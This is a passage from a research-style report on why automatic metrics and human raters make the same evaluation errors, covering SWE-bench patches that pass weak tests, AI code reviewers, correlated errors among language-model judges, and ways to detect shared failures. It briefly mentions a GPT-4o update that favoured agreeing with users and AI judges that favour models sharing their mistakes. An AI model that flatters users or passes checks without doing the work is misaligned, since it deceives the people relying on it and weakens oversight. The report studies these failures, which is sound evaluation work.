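Two other studies from the period addressed what Fry's group had left out. Tao and colleagues (2014), in *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, gave 95 people bugs to fix. Some also got a high- or low-quality generated patch, while others got only the bug's location. Good patches helped people fix more bugs correctly. People with poor patches did worse than those who had only the location, so they didn't simply recognize the bad patches and ignore them. But the study measured the fixes people wrote, not whether they would have accepted the patch as it stood.

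In *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, Smith and colleagues (2015) had GenProg and a similar tool repair programs using one set of tests, then evaluated the results on held-out tests that the tools had never seen. The tools were unlikely to increase the share of held-out tests that a program passed. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break something as to fix something. Novice programmers also tended to write fixes that worked only on the tests they had been given, and the tools did no worse than the novices.

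### A missing case in SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, tests language models on real issues, usually bug reports, from 12 Python projects. For each task, the model receives an issue and the project's code, then writes a patch without seeing the tests. Many of the tests come from the pull request (a proposed change to the code) in which a human developer fixed the issue. These tests show that the developer's fix works, but they weren't designed to catch every mistake a different patch could make.

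*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Its PolyFit function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. The issue was a request for PolyFit to handle missing data. The original test covered only data with gaps in both x and y.

One AI system's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. Suppose the data has four rows, (1, 3), (2, 5), (3, 7) and (4, 9), and some values are missing:

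| What is missing | x values left | y values left | What the patch does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values in row 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5, 9 | Fits the right points |
| Only x in row 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | Raises an error |
| x in row 2 and y in row 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 3, 5, 9 | Pairs 3 with 5 and fits the wrong points |

A correct patch drops the whole row if either value is missing. The original test resembles the first case, so the wrong patch passed. The test Yu's group added, with gaps only in x, exposes the error. The third case would be worse for a user because the function would draw a wrong curve without warning.

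This task was in SWE-bench even though experienced developers wrote its tests, and careful screening didn't remove all such gaps. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how three software experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems in 2024. OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. But the screening mainly targeted unclear descriptions and tests that rejected good solutions, both of which made models look worse than they were. It was less suited to finding tests that were too easy to pass.

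To find those, Yu's group had GPT-4o write additional tests and looked for cases where the human fix and a model's patch behaved differently. Two of the researchers then examined each discrepancy and found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. Of the 584 patches that had passed the tests for those tasks, 92 were wrong. Faults in the program that read the test results had also let through 79 wrong patches, a few of which may be among the 92.

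### Stricter tests and what they reject

Some of the same researchers later searched more aggressively in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They first had GPT-5 write tests for code that depended on the patched lines but that existing tests never ran. Then they had a language model write deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and used each patch to create a test that rejects it.

They applied the new tests to 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, all from the 30 highest-ranked systems. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. Scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points. The leading system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place. The researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by hand according to the type of error. Of these, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others, as the seaborn patch did.

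The new tests can also be too strict, because the researchers derived each task's tests from a single human fix. They checked all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 whose tests required details specific to that fix, and corrected those tests. Even without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, about 15%.

Even the paper's main example is debatable. To resolve an issue in Django, a web framework, a patch had to pass the database password in a way that only accepts text. The human fix converted the password to text first, but twenty-five patches didn't, so they fail if the password is a number. That is a weakness, but a developer could reasonably assume that passwords are always text.

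Tests also commonly reject correct patches. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4%, mostly tests that rejected correct patches. In February 2026 it stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. In that audit, engineers identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of Pro tasks, while an AI-assisted review did so in only 4.1%. Scores on both benchmarks are therefore distorted by wrong patches that pass and correct patches that fail.

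### AI reviewers and plausible wrong patches

Many software teams now have a language model review each patch before it becomes part of the product. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers on 90 AI-written Django patches that had all passed SWE-bench Verified. Based on the SWE-ABS tests, with some corrections, 55 of the patches were wrong and 35 were correct. The models were given the issue and the code and could write and run their own tests, but had no internet access. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

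| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted: low effort | Medium | High | Correct patches rejected, across settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 6–9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 6–20% |

Even the best setting accepted nearly half of the wrong patches. If about one incoming patch in six is wrong, as the SWE-ABS results suggest for Django, then 83.3% are correct before review. Among the patches that Opus accepts at high effort, 91.2% would be correct, so about 9% of the patches that pass both the tests and the review would still be wrong.

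But perhaps the reviewers were right about many of these patches. Shen's group had another copy of Opus judge whether each issue required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. It concluded that 32 of the 55 issues didn't, 6 did and 14 were unclear. The other three patches failed no test, and their faults showed only on reading them. At high effort, Opus accepted 17 of the 32 patches for issues that didn't require the behaviour, but only 1 of the 6 for issues that did. Across all settings, the reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they described the defect that made the patch wrong. They may have decided that it was outside the request.

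No person checked those judgments, and six patches are too few to estimate a rate. Still, the result also casts doubt on the 19.78% figure, which probably overstates how many patches fail to do what the issue asked. The sample covers only Django and isn't representative enough to calculate a corrected figure.

Memorization may also have misled the reviewer. Given only the text of the issue, Opus could reproduce every new line of the official fix for 38 of 67 issues, so it had probably seen those fixes in training. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it fully remembered, and 31% for issues whose fix it remembered only in part. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it knew, though the issues whose fixes it fully remembered could also have been harder.

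Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses a review step of this kind. The results are hardly favorable to this kind of review, and Shen and colleagues conclude that it should complement tests and not replace them.

### How often do human reviewers accept wrong patches?

There is little evidence on this. No study found here gave experienced reviewers realistic patches that passed their tests but were known to be wrong, and then counted how many the reviewers accepted. The closest is the experiment by Wen's group, in which students accepted nearly half of the wrong programs from the model trained on the two simplest tests. But those programs were short answers to contest problems, not changes to a large project that the reviewers knew well.

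*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organization METR, had four maintainers of three projects review 296 AI-written patches from models released in 2024 and 2025. Maintainers decide what goes into a project, and these four did not know who or what had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. This estimate is adjusted for their strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written patches they saw, all of which had been merged (added to the project).

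Some of the rejections were for untidy code, but others were one-signal failures, in which the patch broke something else or didn't solve the problem. The study doesn't establish how many of the patches that maintainers accepted were wrong. Running the SWE-ABS tests on those patches would give a first estimate, since both studies used tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

Records of real projects are harder to interpret. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers had merged 73.5% of the AI-written changes it studied, which were meant to reorganize code. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that looks for likely mistakes and poor style. A few introduced warnings from a security scanner, with no visible discussion of security. But a warning isn't proof of a bug, and many of the same changes removed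 old warnings.

A merge doesn't show that anyone read the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no review, and that the reviews they do get come mostly from other AI agents. A high merge rate could therefore mean that the patches were good, that people were fooled, or that nobody read them.

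### Later reverts as an outside check

Programmers sometimes revert (undo) a change after it causes trouble. Reverts are useful evidence because they provide information that wasn't available when the change passed its tests and reviewers approved it. They are also easy to collect, since every project keeps a record of its changes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and AI eventually wrote about 90% of them. The number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review. Approvals without any comment also roughly doubled.

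Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. That share should have risen if hurried reviewers had let through many more bad changes, so the researchers reasonably take the fall as a sign that quality held up. It is better evidence than the approvals. The total number of reverts must still have nearly tripled, growing almost as fast as the number of pull requests.

A low revert rate is weak evidence that the code is correct, partly because somebody has to run into an error before the patch is reverted. The seaborn patch works until a row of the user's data has a gap in one column and not the other. If the two columns happen to have the same number of gaps, the user gets a wrong curve and may never know. Some GenProg patches stopped a program from releasing memory it no longer needed, so it would fail only when memory ran out, which may never happen.

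Developers who find an error often fix it with another change instead of reverting the original, especially if later code depends on it, and a count of reverts misses those fixes. Recent changes have also had less time to cause trouble, so a company whose code output is growing quickly will have many changes whose errors nobody has found yet. And reverting takes attention, which the reviewers at this company were short of.

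Some reverts have nothing to do with errors, since a team may change its plans. The revert rate also depends on how developers divide their work. If AI leads them to split one large change into five small ones, and one of the five is faulty, the share of changes reverted drops even though the same mistake reached users.

Human fixes have similar problems. Fry and colleagues cite a study of twelve years of operating-system patches, in which 15% to 24% of fixes for bugs found after release were wrong and affected users. A fair comparison would therefore follow AI-written and human-written changes of similar size for the same length of time, and count later repairs as well as reverts.

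## What the cases have in common, and why the errors correlate

Of the seven cases, only the code experiment by Wen's group comes close to answering all five questions used to identify a shared failure. Most of the others either lack an outside check on the outputs that people actually rated or don't rule out that people liked those outputs for good reasons.

| Case | Shortcut | What the metric used | What the raters had | Outside check | Evidence of a shared failure |
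|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer summaries | Writing more | Reference summary | The article, or only the summary | None that settles it | Weak: longer summaries often cover more |
| Misleading reference translations | Matching the reference | Mainly the reference | Only the reference | Source text | Weak: the reasoning is sound, but there are few recorded examples |
| 2018 parity claim | Ignoring the rest of the article | One sentence and its reference | One source sentence | Professionals reading whole articles | Moderate: half the test text also favoured machines |
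| Copies of ChatGPT | Confident, tidy answers | The two answers (GPT-4 as judge) | The two answers | Questions with known answers | Fairly strong, but nobody fact-checked the rated answers |
| GPT-4o update | Agreeing with the user | Users' thumbs clicks | Their own side of the story | Staff testers, complaints after launch | Moderate: OpenAI published no A/B results |
| Stand-in for hurried raters | Handling simple inputs; arguing persuasively | Two easiest tests; an argument without the story | A few tests of their own; three minutes with the story | Full test suite; known answers | Strong for code, disputed for reading questions |
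| Patches that pass tests | Removing features or fixing only the main case | Weak tests | 50 lines of code (GenProg study) | New tests, developers' own fixes | Partial: raters judged maintainability, not correctness |

### Missing evidence and misleading references

The simplest reason for a metric and human raters to make the same error is that neither was given the information needed to detect it, as when both were given the sentence about Ms Li without the rest of the article. More raters would not catch the error, because they would lack the same information.

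A wrong reference, such as the one with "Berlin" instead of "Madrid", does more damage because it gives both signals the same false information.

A developer can at least find these two problems by listing the information each signal received. Errors can also correlate when both signals received all the necessary information.

### Metrics that learn from raters or survive by agreeing with them

COMET and reward models learn to predict human ratings, so the better they predict them, the more closely they reproduce raters' mistakes. Training on many ratings removes mistakes that only one rater makes but keeps those that most raters share. Correcting an automatic score with extra human labels doesn't remove the shared mistakes either, a limitation that *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) acknowledges in its own correction method.

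Choosing metrics by meta-evaluation can have the same effect, even if the metrics were never trained on ratings. In Wen's experiment, it would have favoured the two easiest tests over the full test suite.

This selection is probably weaker than training, because the best metric varies from study to study. Oliva and colleagues describe studies in which ROUGE-4 agreed best with human ratings of news summaries, ROUGE-3 did well on scientific articles, and ROUGE-1 came first on another dataset.

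Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, define what it means for a metric to agree with people for the wrong reason. Let F be the metric's score, H the human score and S some simple attribute, such as length. F is spuriously correlated with S if two things are true:

1. F and H correlate highly on the usual evaluation data but not on a carefully constructed test set.
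2. F still correlates with S on that test set.

In their example, every chatbot reply is either professionally written or ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would seem excellent at judging conversation because its scores would agree with people's ratings. If every reply were grammatical, that agreement would disappear.

They then examined FactCC and DAE, two metrics trained to detect whether a summary is faithful to its article. The simple attribute was copying, which they measured as the average length of the passages copied from the article. The last two columns show how often each metric ranked two summarization systems in the same order as human raters.

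| Metric | Correlation with people | Correlation with copying | Correct order, all systems | Correct order, faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Copying alone | – | – | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| New metric trained to ignore copying | – | – | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Both metrics tracked copying more closely than they tracked people's judgments. This hardly mattered across all the systems, because those that copied more were usually more faithful. But among faithful systems that paraphrased, both metrics did worse than chance.

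However, the definition treats human scores as correct. If people also reward S on the new test set, F and H will continue to agree, and the metric will pass. The definition can therefore find failures of one signal, but to find a shared failure, a researcher would have to replace H with an outside check.

### Cheap cues and limited time

Raters who can't check everything look at what they can judge quickly, such as length, tone, layout or a few simple tests. This is often reasonable, since good answers tend to be fuller and tidier than bad ones. Automatic judges can pick up the same cues without learning them from human raters, because length and tone are in the text, while the facts needed to check it often aren't.

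Giving raters more time would probably help in some cases, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. Having the source article barely changed how raters scored summaries in the study by Liu's group, and Hosking's crowd workers missed most factual errors even though they could look things up.

Some cues affect only people. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each read a page about one of six GPT or Claude models, then worked with that model. The page either described the model accurately or presented it as more or less advanced than it was. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. Doing three tasks with the model narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The quality of their work, as scored by GPT-5, depended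 on the actual model and not on the description.

An automatic judge that reads only the outputs can't share this bias, so comparing its ratings with people's could expose it. Adding more human raters wouldn't expose it if they had all read the same launch announcement. However, Morabito and colleagues measured general impressions of a model, and a description of the model may matter less when people compare two specific answers.

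### Raters who see AI suggestions

A human rating is not a separate signal if the rater got it from a model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers labelled texts for subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a language model. The workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's.

When the researchers then used the labels to evaluate models, a model's F1 score for some labels was as much as 0.56 higher against the assisted labels than against ordinary human ones. The score was higher because people's labels had moved closer to the model's answers, not because the model had improved. Because the tasks were subjective, the assisted labels weren't necessarily worse, but they could no longer provide an independent test.

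The evidence from translation is more encouraging. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had a program mark possible errors before annotators checked the translation and scored it. This cut the time per marked error from 71 seconds to 31. They found that the ratings were as good as before and that annotators showed little tendency to accept the program's marks without checking them. The program was designed to mark too much rather than too little, which probably helps because deleting a false mark is easier than noticing a missing one.

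Zouhar and colleagues also found that they could save almost another 25% of the budget by skipping translations the program rated as likely to be correct. This is riskier because no person looks at those translations, so any errors the program missed in them go uncounted. Even without skipping, annotators may check less carefully after months of seeing mostly accurate marks.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

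A developer might try to keep the signals separate by using one company's model as the judge and giving raters help from another's. That would work better if different models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

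| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | If they had guessed among the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, and that more accurate models did too, even after accounting for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with accuracy in 130 models, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone.

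Shared mistakes distort grading when the judge has no answer key. If a judge would itself give a wrong answer to a question, it will accept that answer from another model. In one comparison by Goel and colleagues, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%). All nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

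Voting among models doesn't remove the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions.

Judges with very different designs may still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. On the items where Jev most confidently disagreed with the human label, the LLM judges gave the same verdict as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Some of those human labels may have been wrong, or may have followed conventions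 that the judges weren't told about.

### How many wrong outputs get past both signals

Suppose the metric approves a share p₁ of all wrong outputs and the raters approve a share p₂. If their errors are independent, both approve p₁ × p₂ of the wrong outputs. If the errors are correlated, the share is

P(both approve) = p₁p₂ + φ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here φ is the correlation between the two signals' decisions on wrong outputs. It is 0 if knowing one decision doesn't help predict the other. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation, the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) uses the same form, a product plus a covariance, for two medical tests that tend to be right or wrong together.

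If a metric and human raters each accept 200 of 1,000 wrong outputs and their errors are independent, both accept 40 of the same outputs, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the share that both accept rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12, or 120 outputs.

| Correlation on wrong outputs | Wrong outputs past both, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 80 |
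| 0.5 | 120 |
| 1 | 200 |

If the human raters' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with this metric's errors, the raters catch 80 of the 200 wrong outputs it let through, rather than the 160 a developer would expect if the errors were independent.

Correlation matters even more when both signals are good. If each approves only 2% of wrong outputs and their errors are independent, both will approve an average of 0.4 of every 1,000 wrong outputs. With a correlation of 0.5, both will approve about 10, or 25 times as many. If each approves 20% of wrong outputs, the same correlation only triples the number that both approve.

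The correlations researchers usually report can't go into this formula. Wen's group found a correlation of 0.59 between the raters' verdicts and the two easiest tests, but that figure covers correct programs as well as wrong ones. Two highly accurate signals would also correlate strongly across all outputs, because both would usually be right.

### Why agreement data can't reveal the problem

To calculate φ, a developer has to know which outputs are wrong. Without an outside check, the developer has only four counts: the outputs that pass both the metric and human review, only the metric, only human review, and neither.

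Suppose half of 2,000 outputs are wrong, and the signals approve wrong outputs as in the example with a correlation of 0.5. Each signal also approves 90% of the correct outputs, independently of the other. The first two rows of the table show the result. The next two show a case where all errors are independent and both signals are more accurate.

| Situation | Outputs | Both approve | Only metric | Only raters | Neither |
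|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated errors | 1,000 correct | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Correlated errors | 1,000 wrong | 120 | 80 | 80 | 720 |
| Independent errors | 1,000 correct | 908 | 45 | 45 | 2 |
| Independent errors | 1,000 wrong | 22 | 125 | 125 | 728 |
| Either situation | All 2,000 | 930 | 170 | 170 | 730 |

The developer sees only the bottom row, which is the same in both situations. The signals agree on 83% of outputs either way, but 22 wrong outputs pass both signals in one situation and 120 in the other.

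More data of the same kind wouldn't help. The four counts must add up to the total, so they provide three free numbers. There are seven unknowns:

- the share of outputs that are correct
- how often each signal approves a wrong output (two unknowns)
- how often each signal rejects a correct output (two unknowns)
- how strongly the signals' decisions depend on each other for wrong outputs and for correct ones (two unknowns)

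Medical researchers face the same problem when no test for a disease is fully reliable. Speybroeck, Praet and colleagues (2011), in *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence*, show that adding tests doesn't solve it if any of them may depend on the others. Three tests give 7 free numbers to estimate 15 unknowns, and five give 31 for 63. Three tests are enough if all are independent, because there are then only 7 unknowns. The researchers combined three tests with experts' estimates of the tests' accuracy, but for Vietnam they had to loosen two of those estimates because they conflicted with the data.

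### The Hui and Walter method

In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests without knowing who was ill. They applied both tests in two populations, each of which provides three free numbers, for a total of six. If the tests are independent, there are also six unknowns: the share of ill people in each population and two error rates per test.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's three assumptions. The disease must be more common in one population than the other, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the tests must be independent once we know whether an animal is infected.

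An evaluation designer could use easy and hard prompts as the two populations. The share of correct outputs would differ between them, but the error rates probably would too. In the misconception experiment at Anthropic, both the crowd workers and the reward model became less reliable as the questions got harder.

The bigger problem is the assumption that the tests are independent, which Lewis and Torgerson consider reasonable only if the tests rely on different biology, such as examining the organs and looking for the pathogen's DNA. A person and a language model reading the same answer are more like two versions of one blood test.

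The method can give very inaccurate estimates if the errors are correlated. Suppose the developer with 2,000 outputs adds a second set, 80% of which are correct, and the signals have the same error rates and correlations as before. Solving the six equations assuming independence gives a false approval rate of 8.6% for each signal, when the real rate is 20%. It also implies that both signals approved only about 6 wrong outputs in the first set, when they actually approved 120. The developer can't detect these errors from the counts, because the solution fits them all exactly.

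Lewis and Torgerson suggest adding a term for dependence, along with more populations or tests so that the model can still be estimated. With only two signals, more populations aren't enough, because every population is a mixture of the same two patterns of decisions, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones. Separating the patterns requires other information, such as a sample of outputs whose correctness is known.

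### Asking for more opinions under a shared bias

Asking more judges to review a doubtful rating can make matters worse, as Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER*. They start with a label that may be wrong, such as "answer A is better than answer B". Judges, human or AI, then support or reject the label one after another. If A is longer and all the judges prefer long answers, each one is biased towards supporting the label.

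In their model, the probability that a judge supports the label is σ(w + d) if the label is correct and σ(−w + d) if it is wrong, where σ is the function that Stiennon's group used to turn a number into a probability. The number w measures how well judges can tell right from wrong, and d measures how strongly the bias favours the label. If there is no bias, d is 0. With w = 1 and a bias of 2, the probabilities are:

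| | No bias | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Label is correct | 73% | 95% |
| Label is wrong | 27% | 73% |

A method that assumes independent judgments uses only the "no bias" column. Each vote for the label multiplies the odds that it is correct by 73/27, or about 2.7, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. If the label is wrong and the bias is present, about seven in ten judges will still support it. Starting from even odds, seven votes for and three against bring the odds to about 55 to 1, so the method assigns a 98% probability to a wrong label. Further votes push that probability towards 100%. Yang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever d is greater than w.

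A method that allows for bias avoids the false certainty but may never show whether the label is correct. Judges support a correct label without bias and a wrong label with bias equally often (73%), so their votes can't distinguish these cases. If the method starts with a 50% chance that the label is correct and a 20% chance of bias, its estimate settles at an 80% chance that the label is correct, no matter how many judges vote. The two rates are equal only when d is twice w, but near that point each new vote still adds very little information.

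Instead of asking whether the label is right, the developer can ask for a new label. This provides new information if the bias distorts new labels and reviews by different amounts, relative to how reliable each is. JABER, the paper's proposed procedure, weighs the cost of accepting a label, reviewing it, replacing it or sending it for a final decision.

In one set of simulations with a high penalty for mistakes, JABER accepted wrong labels in 4.5% of cases, compared with 15.2% for the method that ignored bias. With a lower penalty, it accepted more wrong labels than that method (26.4% versus 22.1%) because it spent less on checking. The simulations also favoured JABER, because they generated the judges' votes from the same model it uses and gave it the strength of each bias. Developers rarely know these strengths, and they can't include a bias they haven't noticed.

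### Metrics and people often disagree

A good deal of evidence suggests that metrics and people do not usually make the same mistakes. In *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) compared how metrics and people ranked systems in nine datasets covering summarization, translation, dialogue and image description. They measured the share of system pairs that two rankings put in opposite order, which would be 0.5 for unrelated rankings.

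| Comparison | Average share of pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|
| Two human criteria, such as readability and content | 0.16 |
| Two automatic metrics | 0.20 |
| A metric and a human criterion | 0.35 |

The metrics' scores were much more similar to one another than to human scores. Even a model that combined all the metrics rarely correlated above 0.4 with human scores. Agreement between two metrics is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

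The close match between human scores on different criteria is harder to interpret. Colombo and colleagues suggest that good systems tend to be good at everything. Raters may also let a general impression affect every score, as Hosking's crowd workers seemed to do when they found more factual errors in answers to the wrong prompt.

In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) found an even sharper disagreement. They compared GPT-3 with BRIO and T0, two models trained on standard summarization datasets. Three people judged the summaries of each article, and a majority vote decided which was best, with ties allowed.

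| Model | Best according to people, CNN | ROUGE-L, CNN | Best according to people, BBC | ROUGE-L, BBC (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |

On BBC articles, ROUGE ranked the three models in the opposite order from people. BRIO and T0 had learned the style of the reference summaries, which raises ROUGE scores but apparently wasn't what readers wanted. Reference-free metrics also failed to match people's rankings, and most gave lower scores to summaries that copied less, as the findings of Durmus and colleagues would predict.

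The comparison is imperfect because people judged summaries of 100 new articles from each outlet, while the metrics scored summaries of 500 older ones from each dataset. GPT-3's summaries were also longer, at roughly 68 words for CNN compared with 58 for BRIO and 40 for T0, so people may have preferred them partly for their length. If so, length was a shortcut in the human judgments but not in the ROUGE scores.

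Both studies used metrics from before LLM judges became common, but in 2026 Rao and Callison-Burch found that newer automatic judges still agreed more with one another than with human labels on all seven sets of graded criteria they tested. On one set of chatbot answers, agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Shared failures are therefore probably a minority of all evaluation errors, and a developer who compares a metric with human ratings will usually find plenty of disagreement to investigate. But none of these studies provides a rate of shared failures. They treat human ratings as the standard, so they can't count the outputs that people and metrics both got wrong. The seven cases can't provide a rate either, since they stand out because someone suspected a problem.

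Frequent disagreement between the two signals also doesn't make their agreement reliable. In the example with 1,000 wrong outputs and a correlation of 0.5, the signals disagree about 160 outputs and both approve 120. A developer who investigates every disagreement would find the 160 errors but miss the 120. The proportion of errors that stay hidden may well be growing, as developers train metrics to predict ratings and raters work with suggestions from AI.

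## How to look for failures that neither signal shows

To find wrong outputs that scored well on both signals, you need evidence that neither signal is based on. The seven steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and each misses some failures.

### 1. List what neither signal can see

A developer should first write down exactly what information the metric and the raters each received. A description of the method isn't enough for this. For example, Chandna and colleagues had to read the code of Wen's experiment to learn that its reward models never received the story. The developer should therefore save the text that actually reaches an LLM judge and look at the screen that raters see. They should also note whether one signal influenced the other, for instance because raters saw AI suggestions or because the metric learned from their ratings.

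The next step is to add whatever would settle correctness but appears in neither list. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) gives an illustrative example. A user asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. An AI system counts the database rows whose location column names that state and answers 2. The right answer is 213, because the organization stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state at the start of each site's code. An LLM judge and a human reviewer could both check the query and approve it, but the people who maintain the data would know that the column is no longer filled in.

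This step takes an afternoon and needs no new ratings. It won't find errors that the metric and the raters both make even when they have all the necessary information, such as scoring an answer higher because it sounds confident.

### 2. Submit trivial systems that should lose

A trivial system uses one suspected shortcut and does nothing else. For summarization, it could copy the article's opening, pick sentences at random or return a summary of a different article. For code, it could delete whatever makes the test fail, as Kali did. If both the metric and the raters score such a system close to the real ones, they probably share a weakness.

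The test system's output must actually be worse than the output it is compared with. A summary of a different article meets this requirement because it is always wrong. A summary padded with a repeated sentence is also a fair test, since it shouldn't score higher than the same summary without the padding. Copying the opening of a news story is a poor test, because journalists put the main facts first and readers may have good reason to like the result.

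*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) included a translator that returns the source sentence unchanged. Some reference-free metrics compare the meaning of the source with that of the translation, and nothing matches the source better than a copy of it. KG-BERTScore had the best overall score of the 24 metrics, but on untranslated text it scored the good translation higher in only about 27% of pairs. That figure averages whole copied sentences with single untranslated words. People would reject a copied sentence at a glance, so human ratings would catch this failure even when the metric misses it.

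Scoring trivial outputs with the metric takes almost no effort, and a couple of hundred human ratings are usually enough, as long as raters see the trivial outputs mixed in with real ones. But real systems rarely rely on one crude trick, and raters who reject pure padding may still prefer a competent summary with a little padding.

### 3. Plant known errors

ACES contains 36,476 examples of 68 kinds of translation error in 146 language pairs. Each example has a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and a translation with a known error. To create omissions, for instance, the researchers machine-translated a sentence in full and again with a phrase removed. In one example, the removed phrase was "to interesting cities on the Danube", which described a cruise.

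The table shows how often three metrics scored the good translation higher. The paper reports these results as a correlation, τ, which converts to a percentage as (1 + τ)/2. Ties count as failures.

| Planted error | BLEU | COMET-22 | COMETKiwi (no reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something left out | 72% | 90% | 92% |
| Something added | 87% | 67% | 68% |
| Mistranslation | 35% | 77% | 80% |
| Noun replaced by a broader term | 7% | 77% | 79% |
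| Related language, such as Catalan for Spanish | 83% | 34% | 32% |

No metric was best at everything. BLEU did terribly on errors that replace a noun with a broader term. The researchers made these errors by changing one noun in the reference, so the bad translation matched the reference more closely than the good one, which was worded differently throughout. Some planted errors also aren't clearly errors. One of the paper's examples replaces "son" with "male offspring", which is clumsy but accurate. Someone should check planted errors before using them.

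Some examples have a correct but vague reference. In one, the German source makes clear that a manager fired a female baker, but the English reference has only "the baker". The metric should score "the female baker" above "the male baker". On examples of this kind, COMETKiwi was right about 84% of the time and the 2020 version of COMET about 55%, although COMET also had the source. Gain and colleagues describe a later study of 47 metrics on ACES that again found that reference-based metrics often fail to use the source.

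Amrhein and colleagues tested only metrics. To look for shared failures, a developer would have raters judge the same examples under their normal working conditions, then count the errors that both the metric and the raters miss. Suppose the metric misses 60 of 200 planted errors, the raters miss 50, and both miss 35. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 15 (60 × 50 / 200). The correlation between their mistakes is about 0.5, which the developer can calculate because all 200 outputs are known to be wrong.

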